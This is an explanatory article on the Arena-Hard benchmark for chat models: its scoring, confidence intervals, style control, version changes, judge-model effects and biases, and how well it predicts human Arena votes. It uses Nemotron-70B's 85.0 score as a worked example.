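The choice of scale can also change the order of the models. Yi-Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI, is ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in the Stanford table but behind it in the published ranking. Neither scale is the correct one, since the judge's instructions don't specify how many slight wins equal a strong one. Arena-Hard's weights favor a model whose best answers are far better than the baseline's, even if it loses narrowly on other prompts.

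### The interval around the score

The script estimates the uncertainty with 100 bootstrap rounds and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting scores. For most models in version 0.1, this range extends about two points on either side of the score. The baseline has no range because the method fixes its score at 50.

These intervals are probably too narrow. The script counts the three copies of a strong verdict as separate battles, although the judge made only one decision. It also treats the two verdicts on a prompt as independent, although they concern the same answers and will often agree.

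For the invented Nemotron verdicts, the script's method would give a margin of about ±1.6 points. Drawing each verdict as a single unit, with its full weight, would widen it to ±2.1. If the judge always gave the same verdict in both orders, the correct margin would be about ±3.0. Arena-Hard's separability figures depend on how often such intervals overlap, so they are probably somewhat too high.

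### Adding style control

In 2024 the Arena team added an optional style control to Arena-Hard. It corrects for the same four features as the version on the voting site, but counts headers, lists and bold text relative to the length of the answer.

With this option, the Bradley-Terry fit does affect the scores. The program estimates the effect of style from all the models' results together, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the data, even though the benchmark never compares it with them directly.

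Style control can change a model's score by a large amount. In November 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led the ranking without style control, with a score of 92.0 and answers that averaged 1,399 tokens. Style control lowered its score to 79.3. The October release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 85.2 to 86.4 and took first place.

### Version 2.0

By late 2024, two models had scored above 90, which left little room to distinguish better ones. The Arena team replaced the prompts, the baseline and the judge in version 2.0. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection lists the version 2.0 data as last updated in May 2025.

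| | Version 0.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 hard | 500 new hard, 250 creative writing |
| Baseline | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 for the official ranking, or GPT-4.1 |
| Verdicts per run | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Style control | Optional, added later | Part of the official setup |

The judging procedure is otherwise much the same: the judge chooses from five verdicts and sees each pair of answers in both orders. Yorke counts 253 coding prompts and 247 maths prompts in the hard set, which makes it even more clearly a test of technical work. The creative-writing prompts broaden the benchmark, but they have a different baseline, so a score of 50 on them is not equivalent to a 50 on the hard prompts.

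Lushtaku and colleagues tested the same models on both versions with one judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B. They used their own scoring method, so these numbers are not comparable with the official rankings, but they do show how much the version matters:

| Model | Version 0.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81 | 50 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 53 | 15 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 51 | 13 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 24 | 4 |

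Every model scored lower on version 2.0 than on version 0.1, by 20 to 38 points. The prompts and the baseline both changed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Because the drops vary so much, no fixed correction can convert a score from one version to the other. A new model that scores 50 on version 2.0 may well be stronger than an older one advertised with a score of 80 on version 0.1.

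### Changing the judge

Scores from different judges are not comparable either, even when the prompts and answers are identical. LMSYS repeated part of version 0.1 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the judge:

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9 | 30.6 |
| Yi-34B | 23.1 | 46.6 |

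As judge, Claude gave its own family higher scores, but the unrelated Yi-34B gained even more. LMSYS read the disagreements and found that Claude tended not to call an answer significantly better. It also treated small errors in code and maths as minor, even when they ruined the final result. Strong verdicts count three times, so a lenient judge can raise a weak model's score considerably without often declaring it the winner. Leniency does not explain every change in score, since the June 2023 version of GPT-4 lost points under Claude.

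Sometimes the judges also applied different criteria. On a programming question, Claude might choose the simple solution that taught the user most, while GPT-4 Turbo chose the most practical one. Either criterion is reasonable, but the published score reflects only one.

Newer judge models still disagree with one another. In Yorke's comparison of GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge lowered the tested model's score by about 4 points. Replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by only 0.2 points, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts, about twice as many as when GPT-4.1 repeated the judging. Two judges can therefore produce almost the same score while disagreeing about which answers were better.

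Old scores are also becoming harder to reproduce. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for both the judge and the baseline of version 0.1. A user in the developer forum thread *Deprecation notice* later confirmed that the judge was gone. Losing the baseline matters less because the test includes its answers. But anyone who runs version 0.1 now needs a different judge, and the results will not match the published ranking. GPT-4.1 may soon be shut down too. The title of an October 2026 thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum gives the date as 14 January 2027.

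### Who still reports it

Arena-Hard was still used in 2026, especially in research on smaller and open models. *RSI Arena* (October 2026) includes version 2.0 as one of its tests. An untuned base model scored 0.6, Nvidia's instruction-trained model scored 12.0 with reasoning turned off, and the ten models under study scored between 1.9 and 11.2. Such models score close together at the bottom of the scale because they are compared with a baseline as strong as o3-mini.

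Lushtaku and colleagues included both versions of Arena-Hard in their JudgeArena software, which lets researchers choose the judge and records the settings of each run. It also supports m-Arena-Hard, a machine translation of the prompts into 23 languages. The translated benchmark has its own baselines and judges, so its scores are not directly comparable with Arena-Hard scores.

Development of the original test has slowed. In January 2026, SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto* listed the last change to the test's code as six months old. Arena has built another automatic system, AutoEval, for its own leaderboards. AutoEval judges answers with a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes instead of a general language model. Arena says this reward model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading judge models.

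AutoEval takes recent prompts and answers from the live site, generates the new model's answers to the same prompts, and has the reward model score both sets of answers. It turns the difference in scores into a probability that a voter would prefer the new answer. Arena then combines these simulated votes with the human votes for other models to calculate an ordinary Arena score. The process takes less than an hour, and Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted on the new model.

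## What does Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B's 85.0 mean?

In October 2024 NVIDIA released the chat model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct (Nemotron for short) and advertised its Arena-Hard score of 85.0. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but it is still a good example for working out what such a score means, because NVIDIA published its method, and both Nemotron and the public model it started from have Arena-Hard scores and thousands of human votes.

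### From 7,000 preferences to a chat model

NVIDIA began with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a finished chat model, and gave it another round of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) describes the steps.

The feedback came from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Three to five paid annotators judged most pairs, rating one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option to declare a tie. Under their guidelines, following the prompt mattered most, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were also supposed to search the internet when unsure of a fact and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs.

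NVIDIA used this feedback to train a reward model in two stages. The reward model first learned to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that annotators had given each answer on its own. It then learned from the comparisons, through a Bradley-Terry penalty that grows with the strength of the preference:

penalty = −m × ln[1 / (1 + e^(−(r_better − r_worse)))]

Here r is the reward for an answer, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the reward model scores the worse answer one point higher, the penalty is 1.31 when the label is "slightly better" and 3.94 when it is "much better". A last adjustment moved the model's weights further in the same direction as the second stage had. The resulting model scored 94.1% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers, and ranked first among more than 140 reward models.

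The final step used the REINFORCE algorithm. For each prompt, the chat model wrote four answers, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm compared each score with the average of the other three. If the rewards were −10, −12, −14 and −16, the first answer would be 4 points above the average of the others and the last would be 4 points below, so training would make answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely. A separate penalty limited how far the model drifted from its starting point. Wang and colleagues saved a version every five steps and kept the one from step 95, using MT-Bench scores to help choose.

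### What the number states

The 85.0 is a prediction, based on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on 500 prompts, that Nemotron would beat GPT-4-0314 85% of the time. Strong wins count three times, so GPT-4 Turbo did not necessarily prefer Nemotron in 85% of its comparisons. More than half of the prompts were about coding. GPT-4-0314 was about 18 months old when NVIDIA published the score.

Wang and colleagues report the score with an interval of ±1.5. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the benchmark's own November 2024 leaderboard lists 84.9, which is practically the same result.

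An Arena-Hard score can be converted into a lead over the baseline in rating points by reversing the Bradley-Terry formula. For a score s:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(s / (100 − s))

A score of 84.9 means odds of 5.62 to 1, or a lead of 300 rating points. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 55.7, which means odds of 1.26 to 1, or a lead of 40 points. NVIDIA's training therefore raised the model's rating by 260 points. The same five-point increase in score adds 35 rating points between 50 and 55 but 80 between 85 and 90.

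| | Nemotron | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Gap in rating points | Predicted win rate for Nemotron against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard score | 84.9 | 55.7 | 260 | 82% |
| With style control | 71.0 | 51.8 | 143 | 69% |
| Average tokens per answer | 869 | 628 | – | – |

Style control, the correction for length and formatting, removes 117 points (45%) of the 260-point gap. Nemotron's answers were 38% longer than its starting model's and about twice as long as the baseline's, which averaged 423 tokens. As with human votes, the correction may remove too much or too little.

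The added length seems to come partly from the annotators' preferences. Their guidelines told them to penalise padding, but a language model classified 64% of their written reasons as discussing how informative the answers were and only 20% as discussing how concise they were. Training for high rewards also seems to have contributed, because the versions that Wang and colleagues trained directly on the annotators' choices, without the reward model, wrote shorter answers than the original Llama.

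### The same two models in human votes

NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct* (2024), the model's information page, reports an Arena score of 1267 ±7 on 24 October 2024. This put Nemotron in 9th place, or 26th with style control.

A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face gives both models' scores at the same point in spring 2025. Nemotron had 1269 points from 7,577 votes, almost unchanged since October, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had 1248 points from 58,675 votes.

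The 21-point gap predicts that Nemotron would win 53% of battles against its starting model. With the two margins of error combined, the gap is 21 points, give or take about 7, so the improvement is real, but it is a twelfth of the 260 points on Arena-Hard.

It would be fairer to compare the 143 points with the human gap under style control, but the copy gives only ranks for that setting, not scores. Nemotron was 37th and Llama 56th without style control, and they were 57th and 63rd with it. The human gap therefore probably shrank too, so correcting for style does not make the two measurements agree.

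### Why the gaps differ so much

Chance does not explain the gap, which would still be 219 points, or 105 with style control, if Nemotron's Arena-Hard score were at the bottom of its interval and Llama's at the top.

Careless voting cannot explain much of the gap either. If attentive voters preferred Nemotron to Llama 82% of the time, as Arena-Hard predicts, about nine votes in ten would have to be random to bring the result down to 53%. Arena's voters are more careful than that. In the maths battles that Jung and colleagues checked, they chose the only correct answer 74% of the time.

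Prompt difficulty could explain more. Li and colleagues compared three pairs of models and found that the stronger model's lead tended to grow as prompts met more of the seven criteria for a hard prompt. Only about 18% of ordinary Arena prompts met six or more. If Nemotron won 69% of battles on those prompts, as the style-controlled scores predict, and exactly half on all others, its overall win rate would be 53.5%, which is close to its rate in the actual votes.

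But this would require Nemotron to have no advantage on easier requests. NVIDIA trained it on general prompts to give more helpful answers, and warns on the information page that it was not tuned for specialised fields such as maths, so an advantage only on difficult technical prompts would be odd. Comparing the two models' scores in Arena's Hard Prompts category would test this directly.

The triple weight on strong verdicts also widens the gap. Stanford AIMS Lab's averages, which space the five verdicts evenly, are 71.5 for Nemotron and 54.0 for Llama. Without style control, applying the same formula to these averages gives a gap of 132 points instead of 260. The comparison is rough because an average verdict is not a win rate, but it shows that about half of the uncorrected gap depends on how the benchmark converts verdicts into battles. Arena does not weight human votes this way.

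GPT-4 Turbo's preferences as a judge probably explain part of the remainder. When the Arena team told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain everything in as much detail as possible, the judge models appeared to favour its answers more. Telling it to be chatty made its answers longer but barely changed its score. GPT-4 Turbo may therefore reward detail more than length, and Nemotron's training had made its answers more detailed. The baseline's short answers would make this difference especially clear, whereas on Arena Nemotron also faced newer models that gave long answers.

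People supplied all the preference labels, so NVIDIA did not teach Nemotron the judge's preferences directly. The reward model's test results support this. NVIDIA's reward model was at most 2.2 points behind a leading rival reward model, which had learned partly from data labelled by GPT-4, on three sets of RewardBench questions where people had decided the right answer, but 11 to 19 points behind on three sets where GPT-4 had decided. The judge's preferences influenced Nemotron indirectly through MT-Bench, which Wang and colleagues used when choosing which version to keep. Another release of GPT-4 Turbo graded the MT-Bench answers.

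### Did Nemotron know more or code better?

Soon after the release, a Hugging Face user, ID0M, in *[EVALS] Metrics compared to 3.1-70b Instruct by Meta*, compared Nemotron with Meta's model and asked whether Meta's was better. NVIDIA's team replied that Nemotron was "not expected to be better on math, coding etc." than the model they had started with. They had used only published preferences and a public reward model, with no new data, to make answers that people might like more.

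Wang and colleagues gave both models the same three tests with fixed answers:

| Test | Subject | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 80.5% | 83.5% |

The results support NVIDIA's statement. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 3-point gain is five more correct programs, which could be due to chance. The changes in knowledge and maths are even smaller. Wang and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the extra training did not erase what the model had already learned.

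A model can gain 29 points on Arena-Hard, a test made up largely of coding requests, without becoming measurably better at writing correct code, because Arena-Hard and HumanEval measure different things. HumanEval runs a short program and records whether it works, while Arena-Hard's judge evaluates the whole answer, including the explanation, the choice of approach and any extra cases covered. A programmer might well benefit from a fuller explanation of equally good code, but the 85.0 does not show whether the code is more likely to run.

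Nemotron's answer to a popular trick question shows how a change in style can sometimes improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues asked several models how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all said two. Nemotron opened with "A sweet question!", wrote out the word one letter per line and correctly counted three. Listing the letters probably helped it count, while the pun only made the reply friendlier. Both could win votes. A single question cannot show how often the longer method helps.

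### Did it edge out GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

NVIDIA's information page states that on 1 October 2024 Nemotron ranked first on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, "edging out strong frontier models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet". TechPowerUp (2024), a technology news site, presented Nemotron in its headline as better than both rivals without mentioning the benchmarks, which made the claim sound general.

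The claim holds for the uncorrected Arena-Hard scores. NVIDIA compared Nemotron's 85.0 with 79.3 for the May 2024 release of GPT-4o and 79.2 for the June release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nemotron's interval does not overlap with either of the others. Arena-Hard's intervals are probably too narrow, but even at nearly twice the width, their combined margin would be about 5 points, slightly less than Nemotron's lead of almost 6.

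The other two benchmarks add only limited evidence of Nemotron's lead. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, Nemotron scored 57.6 and GPT-4o 57.5, a difference far smaller than the standard error of about 1.6. On MT-Bench, Nemotron led Claude by 8.98 to 8.81 on a ten-point scale, but NVIDIA had used that benchmark to help choose the version it released. All three benchmarks used releases of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so they could share the same bias. Wang and colleagues warned that GPT-4 Turbo was generally considered weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and might not be able to judge such models' answers properly.

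The style-controlled scores and the human votes give a different picture:

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard with style control | Arena score, spring 2025 | Arena rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 84.9 | 71.0 | 1269 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 79.3 | 82.2 | 1268 | 23 |
| GPT-4o (May) | 79.2 | 69.9 | 1285 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.3 | 67.1 | 1267 | 27 |

With style control, Claude overtakes Nemotron on Arena-Hard and leads by 11 percentage points, while GPT-4o is about level with Nemotron. Claude's answers averaged 567 tokens, about a third fewer than Nemotron's. In human votes without style control, GPT-4o led Nemotron by 16 points and Claude was level with Nemotron. With style control, both ranked more than 30 places above Nemotron. Voters also liked Nemotron no more than Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, although their Arena-Hard scores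 put Nemotron about 159 rating points ahead.

"Edging out" is therefore a fair description of Nemotron's Arena-Hard result with one family of judge models and no style correction. That result does not establish that people preferred Nemotron to either rival, and the human votes suggest they did not.

Even on Arena-Hard, first place depended on which models were included. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences*, a post updated on 21 October, claimed first place only among models that do not need additional test-time compute, meaning extra computation while answering. This excluded OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, which scored 92.0 and 90.4. By mid-November, a new release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Athene-V2 had also scored slightly higher, leaving Nemotron fifth.

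### What the 85.0 did show

Wang and colleagues wanted to demonstrate that their preference data and reward model were useful for training, and the 85.0 is much better evidence for that. They trained the same starting model in several ways and tested each result:

| Training method | Arena-Hard score | Average answer on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 55.7 | 1,729 characters |
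| DPO, best of three versions | 52.9 | 1,515 characters |
| PPO | 58.6 | 1,843 characters |
| REINFORCE (Nemotron) | 85.0 | 2,200 characters |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the annotators' choices without a separate reward model, did not improve the Arena-Hard score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another reinforcement learning algorithm, used the same reward model as REINFORCE but scored 26 points lower. Wang and colleagues found that REINFORCE was much better at raising the reward, which they attributed to its simpler way of judging whether an answer was better than expected. REINFORCE also sampled four times as many answers per step.

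The choice of reward model also mattered. PPO reached only 49.3 with an older reward model, which was trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings without the new comparisons. The older model was also built on a different Llama model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

These comparisons keep the prompts, judge and baseline the same, which is how Arena-Hard's makers meant developers to use it. They show that training with REINFORCE produced answers that both the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rated far more highly, without a measurable loss in knowledge, maths or coding. The training also took little compute. One run of each stage adds up to about 96 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, not counting runs that tested other settings.

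The score also correctly predicted which model people would prefer. NVIDIA's team had written on Hugging Face that the three benchmarks suggested people might prefer Nemotron's answers to the original Llama's, and that they were testing this on Arena. People did prefer Nemotron's answers, by about 53 wins to 47 in every hundred battles.

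## How well does Arena-Hard predict human votes?

Nemotron's Arena-Hard score correctly predicted that people would prefer Nemotron to the model it was built from, but greatly exaggerated the difference. One pair of models can't show whether that is typical, so the Arena team measured how closely the scores of many models follow the human ranking.

### Three measures of a good substitute

Li and colleagues assess a benchmark on three measures, all of which use the confidence intervals as well as the scores. These three models come from the first Arena-Hard ranking:

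| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 44.7 to 49.0 |
| Mistral Large | 37.7 | 35.8 to 40.3 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 36.1 | 33.6 to 38.3 |

Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Sonnet's interval does not overlap the other two, but those two overlap each other, so two of the three pairs are separated and separability is 67%. Separability is calculated without human votes, so a benchmark could separate every pair and still put every pair in the wrong order.

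Agreement with confidence measures how well the benchmark's ranking matches that of Arena voters. The version LMSYS describes counts only pairs of models whose Arena confidence intervals don't overlap. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates the two models in the same order as Arena, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if their benchmark intervals overlap. Suppose voters clearly rank Sonnet first, Mistral Large second and Qwen third. Sonnet's pairs with the other two models each score +1, and the pair of Mistral Large and Qwen scores 0 because their benchmark intervals overlap, so agreement averages 67%. If voters clearly preferred Mistral Large to Sonnet instead, with Qwen still last, the pair of Sonnet and Mistral Large would score −1 and agreement would fall to zero.

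The pair rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster, much as meteorologists grade predictions of rain. The two scores and their uncertainty give a probability that the first model is really the better one. The penalty for each pair is:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The benchmark's Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if voters rank the first model higher and 0 if they do not. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% for every pair would score 0.25. Mistral Large's lead of 1.6 over Qwen gives it about an 83% chance of being better, so the penalty is 0.03 if voters agree and 0.69 if they disagree. The first two measures do not count this small lead because the intervals overlap. The Brier score does count it, but also penalises confident mistakes heavily.

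### The results from 2024

LMSYS compared three automatic tests on 20 models, using Arena's English-language votes from April 2024 as the truth:

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with confidence | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 91.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

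Arena-Hard did best on every measure. It even separated slightly more pairs than the human votes, which separated 85.8%. The 80.5% cited above for Arena-Hard comes from a later version of the paper.

MT-Bench's agreement score is low because it separated few pairs of models, not because it ranked them badly. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and MT-Bench separated about 43 of them. To get the score it did, it must have put nearly all of those in the same order as the voters. AlpacaEval separated almost as many pairs as Arena-Hard but got more of them wrong, which explains its worse Brier score.

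Human votes separated about 163 pairs of models. Arena-Hard's agreement with those votes was 89.1%, a score that a reversed pair lowers twice as much as an undecided one. Arena-Hard therefore confidently reversed at most about nine pairs, and that many only if it left none undecided.

LMSYS also tested how well a small sample of human votes would predict the full ranking. It drew 20,000 battles between the 20 models at random, or about 2,000 per model. The resulting forecast had a Brier score of 0.08. Arena-Hard's score was slightly better, which is a strong result for a test that costs $25 a model.

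### 89.1% and 98.6%

Li and colleagues (2025) report a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings in their abstract. This figure can't be compared directly with the 89.1% because the two measure different things.

A rank correlation compares two orders and ignores the uncertainty in both. Spearman's version, for n models, is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

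Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models in the same order as human votes, except that it swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on to the bottom. Every model is one place off, so the squared rank differences add up to 20 and the Spearman correlation is 98.5%. Yet the benchmark would put the wrong model first and reverse ten neighbouring pairs. Agreement with confidence might be higher or lower than 98.5%, depending on how many of those pairs the votes and the benchmark could separate.

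The 94.1% is therefore the closest match to the 98.6% in the 2024 table. The two are still not directly comparable, because the newer figure is for scores with style control, a condition the abstract leaves out.

Under the rule stated in the first version of the paper, a pair of models earns 0 if either the benchmark or Arena cannot separate them, and the average covers all pairs. No benchmark could then score above 85.8%, the share of pairs that Arena separated. The published 89.1% must therefore follow LMSYS's definition, which leaves out the pairs that Arena could not separate.

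### A much lower figure for newer models

A larger check on version 2.0 was less favourable. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judge models compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts, making 173,250 comparisons per judge and about 870,000 in total. They could then calculate the ranking with each of the 22 as the baseline ("anchor" in their title) and compare it with Arena's human ranking.

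They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that counts pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and random ordering would average 0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau averaged 0.48 across the 22 baselines, so about 74% of pairs of models were in the voters' order. Tau varied widely with the baseline and was 0.32 with OpenAI's o3 and 0.58 with Qwen3 32B.

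| Judge | Average tau with voters | Lowest and highest, by baseline | Tau when every pair is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.510 | 0.305 to 0.590 | 0.514 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.480 | 0.324 to 0.581 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.415 | 0.295 to 0.505 | 0.429 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.413 | 0.200 to 0.495 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.343 | 0.257 to 0.419 | 0.333 |

The last column shows how well each judge predicts human votes when it compares all the models with one another instead of with a single baseline. This requires far more comparisons and barely improves agreement with human votes. A ranking from one baseline was usually close to the judge's full ranking, with an average tau of 0.90 for DeepSeek-V3. So most of the disagreement with voters comes from the judge and the prompts, and a better baseline can remove only part of it.

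Chance probably inflated the highest values somewhat, since each is the best of 22. The lowest values are more informative because o3 was the worst baseline for all five judges. o3-mini, the official baseline for version 2.0's hard prompts, gave a tau of 0.49 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.54 with GPT-OSS 120B, slightly above average for both.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Part of the gap between 94.1% and 0.48 arises because the first figure is a Spearman correlation and the second is Kendall's tau, which is normally lower for the same two rankings. In the example with ten swapped pairs, Spearman's correlation is 98.5% and tau is 0.89. For typical data, a Spearman correlation of 94.1% corresponds to a tau of about 0.79, so the change of measure explains roughly a third of the drop.

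The 22 newer models were also closer in strength. In 2024 the 20 models' scores ran from 8.6 for Vicuna 33B to 82.6 for GPT-4 Turbo, equivalent to a gap of about 680 rating points. Almost any sensible test would put most of those pairs in the right order. The newer models were all serious competitors from late 2024 and 2025, and none was as far behind as Vicuna. Some pairs were probably too close for voters to separate, so their order in the human ranking is partly chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Arena's scores but not its votes, and they used tau, which counts these pairs like any others. LMSYS's agreement measure leaves them out.

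The judges were different too. Li and colleagues had already found that this could matter a great deal, even with the same prompts and answers:

| Judge for version 0.1 | Agreement | Spearman correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 94.1% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 95.2% | 0.064 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 77.0% | 0.170 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 70.5% | 0.196 |
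| Several judges combined | 91.5% | 96.5% | 0.065 |

The 89.1% figure is therefore for Arena-Hard with GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. With Claude 3 Opus, the test separated almost as many pairs of models but put more of them in the wrong order. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights as judges, so they did not test Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1, the official judges for version 2.0. They expect their findings to apply to commercial judges too, but the official setup might do better.

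A mismatch in style correction probably lowers the newer figure further. The human scores date from 11 September 2025, when Arena's usual text ranking already corrected for length and formatting. The researchers ranked the models by plain win rates against the baseline, without the style control that is part of the official setup, so they were probably comparing corrected human scores with uncorrected automatic ones.

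All of this is consistent with the 2024 result. Arena-Hard scores can separate strong models from weak ones, but they are much less trustworthy for ranking models released in the same year, which is how developers usually use them.

### Why the best and worst models make poor baselines

Arena-Hard compares two tested models only by how each does against the baseline. If both lose to the baseline on a prompt, or both beat it, the verdicts don't show which of the two gave the better answer.

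Suppose 20 models face a baseline, and each verdict is a win or a loss. If the baseline beats ten of them on a prompt, that prompt distinguishes each of the ten losers from each of the ten winners, which covers 100 of the 190 possible pairs. If the baseline beats 18, the prompt distinguishes 36 pairs, and if the baseline beats all 20, the prompt distinguishes none.

In the study, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts could at best show how badly each model lost. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define a baseline's informativeness as the average share of prompts on which two models receive different verdicts, counting "slightly" and "significantly" better as different:

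| Baseline | Informative prompts |
|---|---|
| o3 | 45.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.0% |
| o3-mini | 61.1% |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 ranked near the top and Llama 4 Maverick near the bottom. The most informative baseline was o3-mini, so it was a good choice by the Arena team for models of that generation. More informative baselines also tended to give rankings closer to those from the judge's full comparison.

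A good baseline becomes too weak as models improve, as GPT-4-0314 did in version 0.1. The o3-mini baseline is too strong for small open models.

A poor baseline is easy to spot. In the study, ten prompts were enough to estimate informativeness well, and the strongest and weakest models were among the three least informative baselines. Researchers with only two or three models can avoid the problem by comparing them directly. For three models, this takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as testing each against an outside baseline. To find out whether a new version of a model beats the old one, a developer should use the old version as the baseline.

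### How many prompts are enough?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts it takes to show that one model is better than another, assuming a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Only prompts on which the two models get different verdicts count.

| Win rate on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best baseline | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
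| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Reliably detecting a 55% win rate takes 617 informative prompts. With the best baseline, 61% of prompts are informative, so the benchmark would need about 1,012 prompts in total (617/0.61). Arena-Hard version 0.1 has 500 prompts and version 2.0 has 750, so both are too small for this, though they are large enough to detect a 60% win rate.

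A test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts. In the researchers' simulations, with a baseline of average informativeness, it needed 930 prompts to detect the smallest difference and the simpler test needed 1,143, both more than the benchmark has.

Adding prompts to Arena-Hard would give a more precise measure of the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's. When DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair of models, increasing the number of prompts from 50 to 750 made the results more stable but hardly raised their average correlation with human votes. Rankings based on comparisons with a single baseline did improve with more prompts, and at about 600 prompts they were nearly as good as those based on every pair.

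### What judge models favour

An LLM judge may disagree with voters because it detected errors they missed, or because something irrelevant biased its verdict. Researchers have measured several such biases.

In recent work, the order of the answers has the largest effect on judges' verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from judges in four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and 78.8% for Gemma. Random guessing would change the winner only half the time, so these judges were often following the order.

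Arena-Hard judges each pair of answers in both orders so that neither model benefits from its position, but when the two verdicts cancel out, any real difference between the answers is lost. These judges were compressed 2024 models, so the official judges may well be more consistent.

Answer length has a smaller effect, but swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for it. In LMSYS's experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, asking for more detail lengthened the answers from 328 to 421 tokens on average. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 23.2 to 29.9 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28.0 to 40.8 with Claude 3 Opus. Those gains correspond to about 60 and 100 rating points, although the model itself was unchanged. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, so the figures are an upper limit on the length bias.

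Evidence that judges favour their own writing is more mixed. A strong model may vote for its own answer because that answer is better, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two other models grade the answers and kept only pairs with almost equal grades. Of the 20 models tested, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. More capable models were not reliably fairer. Asking judges to compare the answers on one quality at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

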